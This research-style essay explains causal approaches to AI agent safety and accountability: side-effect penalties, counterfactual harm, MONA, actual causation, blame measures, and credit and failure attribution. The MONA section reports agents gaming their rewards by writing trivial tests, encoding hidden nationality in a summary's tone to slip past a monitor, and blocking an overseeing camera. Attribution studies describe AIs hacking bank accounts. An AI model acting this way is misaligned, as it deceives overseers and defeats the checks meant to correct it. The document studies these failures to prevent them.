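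Using a default policy such as "keep following the road" as the baseline would solve the problem in the coffee example. *Avoiding Side Effects By Considering Future Tasks* (2020) describes such a baseline as what would happen anyway, not as a safe course of action, and leaves open how to choose it. The weakness is that the agent isn't penalised for damage that the default policy would also cause. If the company's staff routinely delete the files of customers who haven't logged in for a year, an agent with their policy as its baseline can delete those files without penalty.

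The measure d can also be poorly chosen. A simple choice is whether the agent can still get back to the baseline state, but this gives every irreversible action the maximum penalty, whether it breaks one vase or a hundred. Relative reachability instead averages, over all states, how much harder the action has made it to reach each one. Suppose an agent has to push a box out of its way and there are 20 possible states. If pushing the box into a corner makes 12 of them unreachable and pushing it sideways makes 2 unreachable, the penalties are 0.6 and 0.1. The simple measure gives both actions a penalty of 1, so the agent pushes the box into the corner because that route is shorter.

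In small simulated worlds, relative reachability with the one-step baseline led to the desired behaviour with the sushi, the vase and the box. Penalties with poor baselines led to worse behaviour than no penalty at all. On a scale where 1 is the desired behaviour and 0 the undesired one, an agent without a penalty scored 0.8 with the sushi and 0.98 with the vase. Relative reachability scored 0 with the sushi when the baseline was the starting state. With the vase, some versions of relative reachability scored 0 when the baseline was the state the world would be in if the agent had never acted.

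All this required a perfect model of what would happen if the agent did nothing, which a support agent doesn't have. In *Challenges for Using Impact Regularizers to Avoid Negative Side Effects*, Lindner, Matoba and Meulemans (2021) judged the early results promising but found important problems unsolved.

### Harm to a person

Reachability treats a lost file and a lost life alike unless someone adds weights. Richens, Beard and Thompson (2022), in *Counterfactual harm*, use the affected person's own utility. The harm of action a, in context x and with outcome y, is how much better off that person would have been under a default action ā:

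h(a, x, y) = Σ P(Y under ā = y* | a, x, y) × max(0, U(ā, x, y*) − U(a, x, y))

The sum runs over the possible outcomes y* of the default action. The probability is counterfactual, so it takes the actual outcome into account, as in the three-step calculation for the failed ticket. The maximum means that only cases where the person would have been better off under the default action count, so a benefit to one patient can't cancel harm to another.

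Suppose a disease kills half of untreated patients. Treatment 1 cures 60% of patients and does nothing for the rest, half of whom recover anyway. Treatment 2 cures 80% and kills 20%. Both have a recovery rate of 80%, so they score equally on an objective based on recovery. Compared with no treatment, treatment 1 harms nobody. Half of the patients killed by treatment 2 would have lived without it, so its expected harm is 0.1. If we subtract λ times the expected harm from the utility, treatment 1 scores higher for any positive λ.

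The figure of 0.1 assumes that the patients killed by treatment 2 were as likely as anyone else to survive without it. The recovery rates alone are consistent with any harm between 0 and 0.2 for either treatment. Distinguishing the treatments requires knowing how each one works, which the rates don't show.

This limitation also helps explain the paper's main theorem. An objective is factual if it depends only on the context, the action and the outcome. A hospital might try to make a factual objective penalise harm by subtracting extra points for deaths after treatment 2. But suppose the treatments swapped mechanisms, so that treatment 1 cured 80% of patients and killed 20%, while treatment 2 cured 60% and had no effect on the rest. The recovery rates wouldn't change, so the objective would still favour treatment 1, even though it would now be the harmful one.

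Richens and colleagues prove that for every factual objective, some change in how actions produce outcomes makes a needlessly harmful policy optimal. A policy is needlessly harmful if another action would have been at least as good for the person on average and less harmful. Retraining the agent after the change doesn't help. The theorem assumes that outcomes matter to the person under the default and at least two other actions. It doesn't cover a patient who would rather die with treatment than live without it.

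An objective that subtracts counterfactual harm never has this fault, as long as its causal model is correct. In the exchanged-treatments example, an agent with an outdated model would keep choosing treatment 1, and the recovery rates would give it no reason to update. The theorem is therefore a good argument that avoiding harm requires counterfactual knowledge, but it doesn't explain where an agent could get that knowledge.

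Penalising risk is a poor substitute for penalising harm. Suppose Alice has invested $80 and expects an average return of $100, with a standard deviation of $100. Her AI assistant can multiply the investment by up to 20, cancel it and return the $80, or make a clever trade that adds a certain $10. An assistant that maximises expected return multiplies the investment by 20, which would turn a loss of $100 into a loss of $2,000. An assistant that penalises variance never makes the clever trade, whatever the size of the penalty. If the penalty is large enough, it cancels the investment, because it treats market swings as if it had caused them. An assistant that penalises harm, measured against leaving Alice's investment unchanged, makes the clever trade if its aversion to harm is strong enough.

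The most realistic test used a statistical model of the drug aripiprazole, fitted to results from randomised trials. The dose with the greatest average benefit was 19.3 mg a day. Lowering the dose could halve the expected harm while reducing the benefit by 0.2%, or cut the harm by 90% while reducing the benefit by 2%. These figures depend on an assumption about which parts of a patient's response would stay the same at another dose.

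### A default action or a default utility?

Beckers, Chockler and Halpern (2022) object in *A Causal Analysis of Harm* that, under this definition, an agent who takes the default action never harms anyone. Suppose a doctor follows the clinical guidelines and the patient has a rare allergic reaction that is far worse than the illness. If the guidelines are the default, the definition finds no harm, but the doctor clearly did harm the patient, accidentally.

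They replace the default action with a default utility, which is roughly how well off the person could expect to be. An action harms someone if two conditions hold:

- The outcome is worse for that person than the default utility.
- The action, rather than some alternative, caused this outcome rather than a better one.

The default utility separates harm from failing to help. Someone who decides not to give a friend golf clubs hasn't harmed the friend, who had no reason to expect them. A diner who leaves no tip harms a waiter in the United States, where waiters rely on tips, but not in countries where nobody expects one.

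"Caused" here means actual causation, a test in which we can hold some facts as they were while we change the action. This matters when a second threat would have caused the same outcome. If a man dies of a heart attack a moment before a cannonball hits him, he would have died even without the heart attack, so by a simple comparison of the two outcomes it did him no harm. But if we hold fixed the fact that the cannonball didn't kill him, he would have lived without the heart attack, so the heart attack harmed him. Richens and colleagues get the same answer from a version of their definition that follows chosen causal paths, but Beckers and colleagues object that it gives the modeller too much freedom in choosing the paths.

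Their main example is a self-driving car that is 8 seconds from hitting a stationary car. Its rules allow the driver, Bob, 10 seconds to take over. It steers into the safety fence and injures him, though less badly than a collision would have. If Bob's default is to be uninjured, the car harmed him. Beckers and colleagues add that harm is strict only if the alternative wouldn't have been worse. If the only options were the fence and the collision, the harm isn't strict, and the manufacturer can argue that it was justified. Bob says the car could have alerted him and that he would have swerved safely. If he is right, the harm is strict. The definition doesn't settle the dispute, but it shows that Bob and the manufacturer disagree about what the car could have done.

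Richens and colleagues reply that the rival definition sometimes finds harm in harmless actions and is too hard to compute for all but simple models. The rival definition couldn't have handled the continuous range of drug doses. Beckers and colleagues expect the models needed in real disputes to be small. Both points seem fair, because a training objective needs an expected amount of harm over many cases, while a dispute like Bob's concerns one event. An agent trained to avoid harm would also have to compute it from its own model of the world, which is how Bellot and colleagues define harm when they ask what we can predict about an AI's behaviour.

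### Rewarding foresight instead of results

Every method so far needs someone to work out what would have happened otherwise. Farquhar, Varma and colleagues (2025), in *MONA*, avoid this by not rewarding an action for its later results at all. The name stands for myopic optimization with non-myopic approval. Ordinary reinforcement learning adjusts each action to raise the present reward plus all expected later rewards. MONA adjusts it to raise only

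r(s, a) + approval(s, a)

where the approval is an overseer's estimate, made without seeing the results, of how useful the action will be. The agent can still learn long plans, but only by taking steps that seem sensible to the overseer.

A causal path still runs from the present action to later states and rewards, but the objective for that action no longer includes the later rewards. By the path criterion for incentives, the agent therefore has no incentive to set up a trick that would increase later rewards. It still has an incentive to mislead the overseer about the present step.

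In one experiment, Gemini 1.5 Flash, a Google language model, wrote tests for a programming problem and then wrote code to pass them. The reward for the tests depended on whether they were valid and correct, but not on whether they covered the whole problem. Suppose thorough and trivial tests both earn 0.9, and the code that follows earns 0.6 on thorough tests and 1.0 on trivial ones. Ordinary training compares the totals, 1.5 and 1.9, and so pushes the model towards trivial tests. MONA compares only the rewards for the tests, which are equal, so it doesn't push the model towards either kind. In the experiment, ordinary training led to trivial tests and poor code. MONA earned less of the measured reward but did better on a separate set of good tests.

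In the second experiment, the same model summarised a loan application without the applicant's nationality, then decided from the summary alone. The researchers built the data so that nationality always predicted the right decision, while cash flow predicted it only 70% of the time. Another model penalised any mention of nationality in the summary. With ordinary training, the agent almost never triggered the penalty, yet it scored higher than anyone could without knowing the nationality. When the researchers changed only the nationality in each application, the agent's score fell sharply. It had learned to pass on the information through tone, describing the same finances more doubtfully for an English applicant than for a Welsh one. The MONA agent scored about as well as cash flow allows, and changing the nationality made no difference to its score. Changing the nationality is an intervention,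 so it gives better evidence of whether an agent uses nationality than the original scores alone.

The third experiment used a grid in which an agent was supposed to push one box into a hole while a camera watched. An agent that planned far enough ahead blocked the camera with one box and then collected the reward twice, but the MONA agent didn't.

The protection depends on keeping results out of the approval. In the loan task, the researchers tried scoring each summary by having a frozen model make a decision based on it, then checking that decision. The agent again learned to hide the nationality in the summary's tone, and the frozen model responded to that tone. *Extending MONA in Camera Dropbox* (2026), which reproduces the grid experiment and adds learned approval, treats how to construct approval as an open problem.

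MONA also lowers performance, because the agent gives up good strategies that people can't follow along with bad ones. In 2016, AlphaGo played a move against the champion Lee Sedol that experts first took for a blunder and later called brilliant. An agent trained on experts' approval would probably never learn such a move. In the grid, when the approval was very noisy, the agent had to plan several steps ahead to do the job at all, but when it planned too far ahead, it blocked the camera again. MONA also can't prevent tricks that fit into one step, such as writing code that simply contains the expected answers, so designers have to keep the steps short enough to judge. Farquhar and colleagues didn't recommend MONA for the systems of early 2025, because those systems could still do only limited damage.

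### What each method has to know

| Method | What it must know about causes | Who supplies this | What happens when it is wrong |
|---|---|---|---|
| Path-specific objective | Which variables are delicate, and how they would develop under the default | Designers, usually with a simulator | The agent exploits a variable nobody marked, or changes a marked one by accident |
| Side-effect penalty | What would have happened if the agent had done nothing or followed the default | Designers choose the baseline and a simulator computes it | The agent blocks other people's actions, undoes its own good work or does damage for free |
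| Counterfactual harm | How each person would have fared under the default, given what happened to them | Whoever builds the causal model | The agent avoids a harmless action or chooses a harmful one, and outcome data may not reveal it |
| MONA | How useful each step is likely to be | The overseer, by judgement | The agent performs poorly, or learns to mislead the overseer within a step |

MONA needs no explicit causal graph, but the overseer still makes a causal judgement when approving a step, because they have to predict what it will lead to. Of these methods, MONA requires designers to know the least about the environment. It is also the only one tested here by training language models. The path-specific objectives and side-effect penalties were tested in small simulations, and the harm penalty in a model of drug doses.

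None of the four would help much with the ambiguous requests that caused the most trouble for the email and calendar agents. If a user asks an agent to cancel "the Friday meeting" and there are two, a causal model can predict the effects of cancelling each but not which one the user meant, so the agent has to ask.

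## When is an agent to blame for an outcome?

Suppose the agent cancels the wrong Friday meeting without asking, and the company loses a client. To work out what caused the loss, lawyers usually start with the but-for test, in which they check whether the outcome would have occurred without the action. If the client would have stayed had the meeting gone ahead, the cancellation is a but-for cause of the loss.

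The but-for test fails when another cause would have been enough to produce the same outcome. Say the company has two agents, A and B, that review invoices, and its payment system pays any invoice that at least one of them approves. Both approve a fraudulent invoice and the money goes out. If either agent had rejected it, the other's approval would still have released the money, so according to the test, neither approval caused the payment.

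### Three conditions for an actual cause

An actual cause is an event that caused a particular outcome in a particular case. The computer scientist Joseph Halpern and Judea Pearl first defined it with structural causal models in 2001, and Halpern (2015), in *A Modification of the Halpern-Pearl Definition of Causality*, simplified the definition. A set of events is an actual cause of an outcome if it meets three conditions:

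1. The events and the outcome all happened.
2. We can freeze some other variables at the values they really had, then change the events in the set, and the outcome no longer happens.
3. No smaller part of the set meets the first two conditions.

We may also freeze nothing, so every but-for cause is an actual cause.

If we change only A's approval to a rejection, B's approval still releases the money. Holding B's approval fixed makes no difference, because B did approve. A's approval alone therefore fails the second condition, and so does B's. If we change both approvals to rejections, nobody pays the invoice. The two approvals together are the cause of the payment, and each is part of that cause.

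Earlier versions of the definition let us give other variables values they never had. We could then imagine that B had rejected the invoice, which would make A's approval decisive and a cause by itself. The stricter version has the advantage of distinguishing this case from a system that requires both approvals, in which each approval is a cause by itself.

Freezing matters once we know more about how the payment happened. Suppose the system pays on the first approval it receives, and A's arrived first. We add two variables to the model, one for whether A's approval released the money and one for whether B's did. B's approval didn't release the money, and if we freeze that fact and change A's approval to a rejection, the money isn't released. A's approval is therefore a cause by itself. Changing B's approval has no effect, whatever we freeze.

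Halpern gives a further variation, in which the model records whether one event or both led to the outcome. The three models give different verdicts on the same payment:

| What the model records | A's approval | B's approval |
|---|---|---|
| The two approvals and the payment | Part of the cause | Part of the cause |
| Also which approval released the money | A cause | Not a cause |
| Also whether one agent approved or both did | A cause | A cause |

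Halpern regards this as a strength, because the variables in a model express what we care about. That seems right when investigating how the system works. It is uncomfortable when assigning fault, because B made the same mistake as A and avoids blame only by being a few milliseconds slower. The company should at least choose its variables before it knows which agent they will favour.

The definition also gives credit where most people would not. In one example, a bodyguard puts an antidote in a man's coffee, and an assassin then adds poison only because the antidote is there, to make the bodyguard look good. If we keep the poison but remove the antidote, the man dies, so the definition counts the antidote as a cause of his survival. A security agent could earn credit in the same way by provoking an attack that it then blocks. To avoid this, Halpern excludes comparisons with abnormal situations,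 such as one in which the assassin poisons coffee that has no antidote in it, but this requires someone to decide what is normal.

### Degrees of responsibility and blame

*Examining Social Attribution in LLM Reasoning* (2026), which draws on psychological models of blame, stresses that someone can be causally involved in an outcome without being responsible for it, and responsible without being to blame. For example, a person who is responsible may have a good excuse.

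Chockler and Halpern (2004), in *Responsibility and Blame*, turn the yes-or-no notion of cause into a number. They use the original definition, under which each approval is a cause by itself. If an event is a cause, its degree of responsibility is

1 / (1 + k)

where k is the smallest number of other changes that would make the event decisive. An event that isn't a cause has a degree of 0.

If a candidate wins by 11 votes to 0, five other voters would have to switch before any one vote could decide the result, so each voter's degree of responsibility is 1/6. If the vote is 6 to 5, each majority voter's vote is decisive, so each has a degree of 1. In the simple model of the payment, one other change would make either agent's approval decisive, so each agent has a degree of 1/2. If the company required both approvals, fewer fraudulent payments would get through, but each agent would have a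 degree of 1 for any that did.

These numbers add up to 6 for the majority in the close vote and to less than 2 in the unanimous one, so they aren't shares of a fixed total. They match people's judgements fairly well. *Explanation in Artificial Intelligence* (2017) describes an experiment by Gerstenberg and Lagnado in which groups played a game of counting triangles. The Chockler–Halpern measure predicted participants' judgements of responsibility better than either a simple counterfactual test or a measure of how far each player's count was from the right answer.

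Responsibility depends on the facts, including facts the agent couldn't know. Chockler and Halpern define an agent's degree of blame as its average degree of responsibility over the situations it thought possible before it acted, weighted by the probability it gave each. In their example, a firing squad has ten shooters, and only one rifle has live bullets, but nobody knows which. The shooter with the live bullets has a degree of responsibility of 1 for the prisoner's death, and the others have 0. If each shooter thinks every rifle is equally likely to be the live one, each has a degree of blame of 1/10.

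Suppose agent A expected B to approve the invoice with probability 0.95. If A knew the invoice was fraudulent, its blame for the payment is 0.95 × 1/2 + 0.05 × 1 = 0.525. If it thought there was only a 2% chance of fraud, its blame falls to about 0.01. But suppose A was instructed to compare the bank details with the supplier's file, and that check would have raised its estimate of the chance of fraud to 90%. A's blame is then about 0.47 if we judge it by what it should have believed.

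Chockler and Halpern don't specify which beliefs to use, but they note that different legal theories have used what a person believed, what they should have believed and what they came to believe afterwards. For a language-model agent, what it should have believed is usually the most workable choice, because we can read its context and instructions in the log. It is often unclear what the model believed, or whether its written reasoning shows its actual beliefs.

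### Alternatives and their cost

A man who could have saved a stranger only by giving up his own life has a degree of responsibility of 1 for the stranger's death, yet few people would blame him. Halpern and Kleiman-Weiner (2018), in *Towards Formal Definitions of Blameworthiness, Intention, and Moral Responsibility*, therefore count what the alternatives would have cost. They compare the action a with an alternative a′:

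δ = max(0, P(outcome | do(a)) − P(outcome | do(a′)))

blameworthiness relative to a′ = δ × (N − extra cost of a′) / N

The extra cost counts as zero if a′ costs less than a. N is larger than the cost of any available action, and a larger N makes cost matter less. The blameworthiness of a is the highest value across all alternatives a′.

A hard support ticket goes unsolved 70% of the time if the agent keeps it and 50% of the time if it escalates, so δ is 0.2. Escalating costs a tenth of the value of a solved ticket. The agent's blameworthiness is 0.2 × 0.9 = 0.18 if N equals the full value of a solved ticket, and 0.1 if N is a fifth of that value. The theory doesn't determine N, and Halpern and Kleiman-Weiner accept that the choice is partly subjective.

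An agent is to blame for an outcome only if another available action would have made that outcome less likely. In one example, six people are in danger and someone can pull a lever. Five will die whatever happens, but pulling the lever cuts the sixth person's chance of death from 1 to 0.2. Someone who does nothing has no blameworthiness for the five deaths, and a blameworthiness of 0.8 for the sixth if pulling the lever requires no sacrifice.

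Praise needs a different comparison from blame. A man who leaves his neighbour alone could have shot him, so the formula implies that he made a large difference to the neighbour's survival. To avoid praising him for that, Halpern and Kleiman-Weiner compare a good deed only with a default action, usually doing nothing. Choosing the default is as awkward here as in the definitions of harm.

Overfishing is the most troubling case for their account. The fish stock collapses if more than a couple of fishermen exceed their limit, and each fisherman correctly expects nearly all the others to exceed theirs. Holding back would almost certainly change nothing, so each fisherman's blameworthiness is close to zero, even though together they could easily have prevented the collapse. The same reasoning applies to the two invoice agents. If A knows the invoice is fraudulent but believes B will approve it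 with probability 0.95, rejecting it lowers the chance of payment by only 0.05. A's blameworthiness is then at most 0.05, while its degree of blame on Chockler and Halpern's measure is 0.525.

For this case, Chockler and Halpern's figure seems closer to what we want, because "the other one would have approved it anyway" is a poor excuse for approving a known fraud. Halpern and Kleiman-Weiner suggest treating the group as a single agent, whose blameworthiness is close to 1, and then dividing that figure among the members. They leave how to divide it to further research, and the division gets harder as more agents share responsibility.

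### What the agent was trying to do

None of these numbers depends on whether the agent wanted the outcome. In *The Reasons that Agents Act*, Ward, MacDermott and colleagues (2024) define an agent as having intended an outcome if guaranteeing that outcome under some other action would have made the other action at least as good for the agent. For example, Alice waters her plants, but she wouldn't bother if they were certain to grow anyway, so she intended their growth.

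The full definition compares the agent's policy π with an alternative π̂:

E[U under π] ≤ E[U under π̂, with Y as it would be under π]

Y is a set of outcomes in particular circumstances. The agent intended those outcomes if this inequality holds for Y but for no smaller set. Using a set allows for mixed motives. For example, someone may give to charity to help people, impress friends and pay less tax, and might keep the money if any one of these reasons were missing. The definition counts all three outcomes as intended, but not the newsletter the donor receives afterwards.

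Halpern and Kleiman-Weiner had proposed a similar test, but Ward and colleagues found that it can count an outcome as intended even when the agent has no influence over it. For example, a recommender system rewarded for watch time could intend the watch time it gets while a user is asleep with the app running. Under Ward and colleagues' definition, an agent can intentionally cause an outcome only if its decision is an actual cause of that outcome according to its own model of the world.

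We can sometimes test for intention without access to that model by guaranteeing an outcome and checking whether the agent changes its behaviour. Ward and colleagues apply this idea to earlier experiments with CoinRun, a video game in which the player runs right to collect a coin. One agent had trained only on levels with the coin at the far end. When researchers put the coin directly in front of this agent, it still ran to the end, so getting the coin wasn't a sufficient reason for its behaviour. Another agent, which had trained with coins in many places, did change its route.

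Such a test gives suggestive evidence at best about deployed agents, because it matches the definition exactly only if the agent responds optimally to every intervention, and because checking every combination of possible motives isn't feasible.

Side effects that the agent foresees are the hardest case for the definition. Suppose a man burns down his garage for the insurance money, knowing that the fire will also destroy his neighbour's car. He would be just as keen to start the fire if the car were certain to be destroyed anyway, so by the definition he didn't intend to destroy it. Ward and colleagues point out that the definition describes what lawyers call direct intent. Indirect intent also includes side effects that were almost certain, and in that sense he did intend to destroy the car. Similarly, an agent that deletes one customer's files to make room for another's may not have intended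 the loss, but it can still be fully blameworthy if it had an easy alternative.

Backups are a problem for this definition too. Suppose A and B both approve the invoice in order to get the fraudster paid, and either approval is enough to release the payment. Because B approves it, the payment goes out whatever A does, so A doesn't count as intentionally causing it. The same is true of B, so by this definition neither of them intentionally caused the payment.

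### What no experiment can settle

Only one agent decides in the ticket queue, so there is no backup, but the company still can't find out whether keeping the ticket caused the customer's problem to stay unsolved. Among hard tickets, the chance of a solution is 0.5 if the agent escalates and 0.3 if it keeps the ticket. Of 100 such tickets, the specialist would solve 50 and the agent 30, but we can't work out from these totals how many tickets both would solve.

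Let x be the number of tickets that both would solve. It can't be more than 30, because the agent solves only 30, and it can be as low as 0, because 50 and 30 fit into 100 without overlapping. The specialist alone would solve 50 − x. The agent fails on 70, so the share of its failures that escalation would have rescued is

(50 − x) / 70

This lies between 20/70, or 0.29, and 50/70, or 0.71.

| Out of 100 hard tickets | Most overlap | Separate luck | No overlap |
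|---|---|---|---|
| Both would solve | 30 | 15 | 0 |
| Only the specialist would solve | 20 | 35 | 50 |
| Only the agent would solve | 0 | 15 | 30 |
| Neither would solve | 50 | 35 | 20 |
| Share of the agent's failures that escalation would have rescued | 0.29 | 0.50 | 0.71 |

The first two columns correspond to the two noise models of the ticket queue, which gave 0.29 and 0.5. No randomised trial, however large, can distinguish the three columns, because each ticket goes to either the specialist or the agent, never both. The same calculation for easy tickets gives a range from 0.5 to 1, and if the managers don't know whether the ticket was hard, the combined range is 0.36 to 0.82. A court that asks whether escalation would probably have saved the customer could answer yes or no without contradicting the data.

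Knowing how tickets get solved can narrow the range. If a specialist can solve every ticket the agent can, the first column is right and the answer is 0.29. If the agent mostly solves problems that specialists are bad at, the answer is closer to 0.71. The company could also pass the agent's failures to a specialist and count how many the specialist solves. That would estimate the share directly, provided the agent's attempt hadn't changed the fault or annoyed the customer.

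Halpern and Kleiman-Weiner's measure avoids this problem. It compares the chance of failure under each action, and the managers can estimate both chances in a trial. They can therefore show that keeping a hard ticket was a poor decision, with δ = 0.2, without knowing whether that decision lost them this customer.

### How people divide blame between a human and an AI

Carro and Lagnado (2026), in *Human Attribution of Causality to AI Across Agency, Misuse, and Misalignment*, ran five online studies with participants from the United Kingdom and the United States. Each participant read a story in which a human and an AI contributed to the hacking of bank accounts, then rated each of them from 0 to 100 for causality and blame. These are the rounded averages from the first three studies:

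| Story | Participants | Causality, human | Causality, AI | Blame, human | Blame, AI |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| User asks for money, AI decides to hack (first study) | 50 | 42 | 80 | 45 | 78 |
| User tells the AI to hack | 54 | 82 | 62 | 87 | 47 |
| User asks for money, AI decides to hack (second study) | 56 | 51 | 80 | 50 | 74 |
| AI chooses both the goal and the hacking | 52 | 48 | 78 | 49 | 73 |
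| AI tells a human to hack | 78 | 84 | 56 | 87 | 57 |
| AI asks a human for money, human decides to hack | 82 | 93 | 27 | 94 | 26 |

The second row is good evidence that people look beyond the but-for test. Participants also estimated how likely the hacking would have been without each party, averaging 24 out of 100 without the user and 22 without the AI. They judged the two about equally necessary but gave the user 40 points more blame.

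People blame an AI much more when the harmful decision is its own. The AI carries out the hacking in both the second and third rows, but its blame score rises from 47 to 74 when hacking is its own idea. The score doesn't rise further when the AI also chooses the goal. People also judge humans more harshly than AIs for the same act. A human who hacks on an AI's orders scores 87 for blame, compared with 47 for an AI that hacks on a human's orders. Carro and Lagnado think this is because people see a human as freer to refuse.

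In the fourth study, with 159 participants after exclusions, the story included the AI's developer. Participants gave the developer a large causal role, which was about the same whether it had ignored its own safety tests or never run them. The user's ratings were lower than in the earlier stories, while the AI's hardly changed.

The fifth study, with 80 participants per story, described the AI as a language model that plans and a tool that acts. When the user had only asked for money, participants gave the tool a blame rating of 79, the language model 70 and the user 28. In the second study, where the user did the same thing but the story treated the AI as one system, the user's blame rating was 50.

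That last comparison is weaker than it looks because the two studies recruited participants separately, and the later group was about eight years older on average. All five studies also used a single crime. Carro and Lagnado cite earlier work with mixed results, in which people blamed self-driving cars more than human drivers but blamed a farming robot less than a person who made the same decision.

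### Does it make sense to blame an AI?

Participants readily blamed the AI, but that doesn't show they were right to. Burgess (2026), in *Legal Responsibilities Using Autonomous Agents For Artificial Intelligence*, argues that the law could extend responsibility to AI agents. Several companies may have built an agent's parts, and its effective design changes with each request, so it may be impossible to trace a decision to a particular person. Under Burgess's rule, whoever receives a request and can refuse it is responsible for acting on it, so the language model is responsible for its reply and the agent for carrying it out. He imagines the law treating agents first as artefacts, then like minors, and only later as responsible individuals.

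One objection is that an agent refuses a request only if its training has made it likely to, so the blame leads back to the developer. Burgess compares this to saying that a person is a product of their culture, which is true but doesn't stop us from holding adults responsible. The comparison is limited because a developer chooses how to train a product it will sell and can test the result, while no one designs a culture this way. Burgess himself gives the agent's owner "ultimate responsibility" and the user "final responsibility" for using the system at all, which doesn't help much when the two blame each other.

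Some of the reasons for blaming only people are practical. An AI agent has no money to compensate anyone, and we don't know whether blame or punishment means anything to it. Engineers can retrain it without blaming it, and blaming it may give its makers an excuse.

On the formal measures, finding the AI fully responsible doesn't reduce the responsibility of the user who told it to hack or the developer who ignored the tests, because degrees of responsibility aren't shares of a fixed total. But people don't seem to reason that way. In Carro and Lagnado's studies, participants gave the user lower ratings when the story brought in a developer or divided the AI into parts, although nobody had asked them to split a fixed amount of blame.

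We can reasonably say that an agent was at fault if we mean that, given what it had in its context, its policy chose a worse action when it could have chosen a better one without giving up too much. Engineers can test this causal claim and use the result to work out what to change. Moral blame would require more, and none of these definitions establishes it.

Who should pay for a harm is a separate question from who is to blame for it. Under strict liability, a manufacturer may have to compensate someone for damage from a defective product even if it took reasonable care. A company could accept a similar duty for its support agent and refund the customer who left, even though nobody can tell whether a specialist would have solved the problem.

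## How can the action behind a success or failure be found?

A company that refunds a lost customer still has to decide what to fix. The measures of blame start with a specific action, such as keeping a ticket. But a long run can contain sixty or more actions, most of which may have made no difference to the outcome.

Researchers who train agents call this problem credit assignment, which means working out how much each action contributed to a later reward. Researchers who debug agents call it failure attribution and look for the step that made a run fail. Both tasks require knowing how the outcome would change if the agent had chosen differently at that one step.

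### Credit during training

The usual measure in training is the advantage of taking action a in state s:

A(s, a) = Q(s, a) − V(s)

Q(s, a) is the expected reward if the agent takes a and then follows its policy. V(s) is the expected reward if the agent instead draws its action from the policy. The advantage therefore compares an action with a fresh draw from the same policy.

The support agent escalates a hard ticket 80% of the time. Escalating solves it with probability 0.5 and keeping it with probability 0.3, so V is 0.8 × 0.5 + 0.2 × 0.3 = 0.46. The advantage of escalating is therefore 0.04, and the advantage of keeping the ticket is −0.16. Escalating gets little credit because the agent would probably escalate again if it chose again. If the agent always took the same action in some state, that action's advantage would be zero, however harmful it was.

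Nobody knows Q and V in advance, and the reward often arrives only at the end of a run. GRPO, a popular method for training language models, does not estimate Q and V for each action. It runs the model several times on the same task and gives every token in a run the same credit, equal to the run's reward minus the group's average. If two of four runs succeed, each token in those two gets +0.5 and each token in the others gets −0.5.

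Zhang (2026), in *From Reasoning to Agentic*, a survey of 69 papers on credit assignment for language models, points out that when a whole run gets a single reward, a wrong tool call on turn 3 gets the same penalty as dozens of correct actions after it. Over enough runs this averages out, because harmful actions turn up more often in failures. But agents' runs are long, averaging about 64 turns and 131,000 tokens in one coding setup. Zhang estimates that with 100 turns, the signal about any one action is roughly a hundred times weaker, relative to the noise, than with a single turn.

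Most newer methods are designed to give each step its own credit. VinePPO stops a response partway, samples several continuations and uses their average reward to estimate V, the expected reward from that point. SPRO removes one step from a solution and measures how much this lowers the model's chance of reaching the right answer. Other methods train a second network to predict the reward, or use a language model to judge each step.

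Zhang ranks these methods by how much they reveal about causes. The highest-ranked method is to restore the exact state before an action, try both the action and an alternative, and let the run continue under the same rules. The lowest-ranked is to ask a language model for its opinion of a step, although that opinion can still be useful for training.

Zhang also proves that a log may not even show whether an action helped. Suppose an agent phones half its customers and emails the rest, choosing based on something the log doesn't record, and every customer is satisfied. Perhaps a call would have satisfied everyone, while an email would have satisfied only the customers who got one. The log would be the same if the effects of calls and emails were swapped. Calling everyone instead of emailing everyone would raise the satisfaction rate by 50 percentage points in the first case and lower it by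 50 in the second.

### Several agents and one reward

When several agents share a reward, the same comparison can separate their contributions. A difference reward is the team's reward minus the reward the team would have received if one agent had taken a default action instead:

Dᵢ = R(all actions) − R(all actions, with agent i's replaced by the default)

As with the definitions of harm, someone has to choose the default. COMA, which Jakob Foerster and colleagues published in 2018, uses the agent's own policy πᵢ instead:

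Aᵢ = Q(s, a) − Σ πᵢ(a′) × Q(s, a with agent i's action replaced by a′)

The sum runs over the actions a′ that agent i could have taken, with the other agents' actions held fixed. It is the counterfactual baseline, the expected reward if only agent i drew its action again. A network learns to predict Q from the actions of all the agents, so COMA doesn't have to rerun the environment for each alternative.

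Suppose the two invoice agents lose 1 point whenever the company pays a fraudulent invoice, and each approves such an invoice with probability 0.3. As before, one approval is enough to release the money. If A approves and B rejects, A's baseline is −0.3 and its credit is −1 − (−0.3) = −0.7. B's credit is 0, because A's approval releases the money whatever B does.

If both approve, each gets a credit of 0, since the other's approval would have released the money anyway. COMA can therefore miss a backup cause, just as the but-for test does. Training still corrects A, because B rejects 70% of fraudulent invoices and A gets negative credit for approving those. But if B approved every invoice, A would never learn from this signal to reject one.

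### Reading the log

Failure attribution usually starts with a finished log. Zhang, Yin and colleagues (2025), in *Which Agent Causes Task Failures and When?*, introduced Who&When, a set of 184 annotated failures from 127 systems in which several language-model agents work together. They call a mistake decisive if correcting it turns the failure into a success. Let Z(τ) be 1 if run τ fails and 0 if it succeeds, and let τ(i, t) be the run after we correct what agent i did at step t. The mistake is decisive if

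Z(τ) = 1 and Z(τ(i, t)) = 0

If several mistakes qualify, the earliest one counts as the cause.

Three experts produced the labels by reading the logs, without running the experiment this definition describes. They spent about 84 hours, were unsure about 15% to 30% of their own annotations, and settled the doubtful ones by discussion. The definition also assumes that the actions after the correction become correct too, whereas in a real rerun the same fallible agent would continue from the corrected step. Taken literally, this assumption makes the first real mistake decisive in almost every run where the damage isn't permanent.

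The researchers then asked GPT-4o to find the labelled agent and step in three ways. These are averages over both types of system in the dataset, with and without the right answer to the task:

| How the model read the log | Right agent | Right step |
|---|---|---|
| All at once | 53.5% | 8.7% |
| One step at a time, stopping at the first mistake | 32.1% | 14.2% |
| By repeatedly choosing the half with the mistake | 40.5% | 13.6% |
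| Random guess | 20.6% | 11.6% |

The best score for the agent and the best score for the step come from different methods, and 14.2% is barely better than guessing.

Labeling errors may explain some of this failure. In *DoVer*, Ma, Zhang and colleagues (2025) reviewed 29 of the runs and considered the label uncertain in 14. GPT-5's answer matched the label in 53% of the clear cases and 7% of the uncertain ones. The samples are small, and a run that is hard to label is probably also hard to diagnose, so we can't attribute the whole gap to bad labels.

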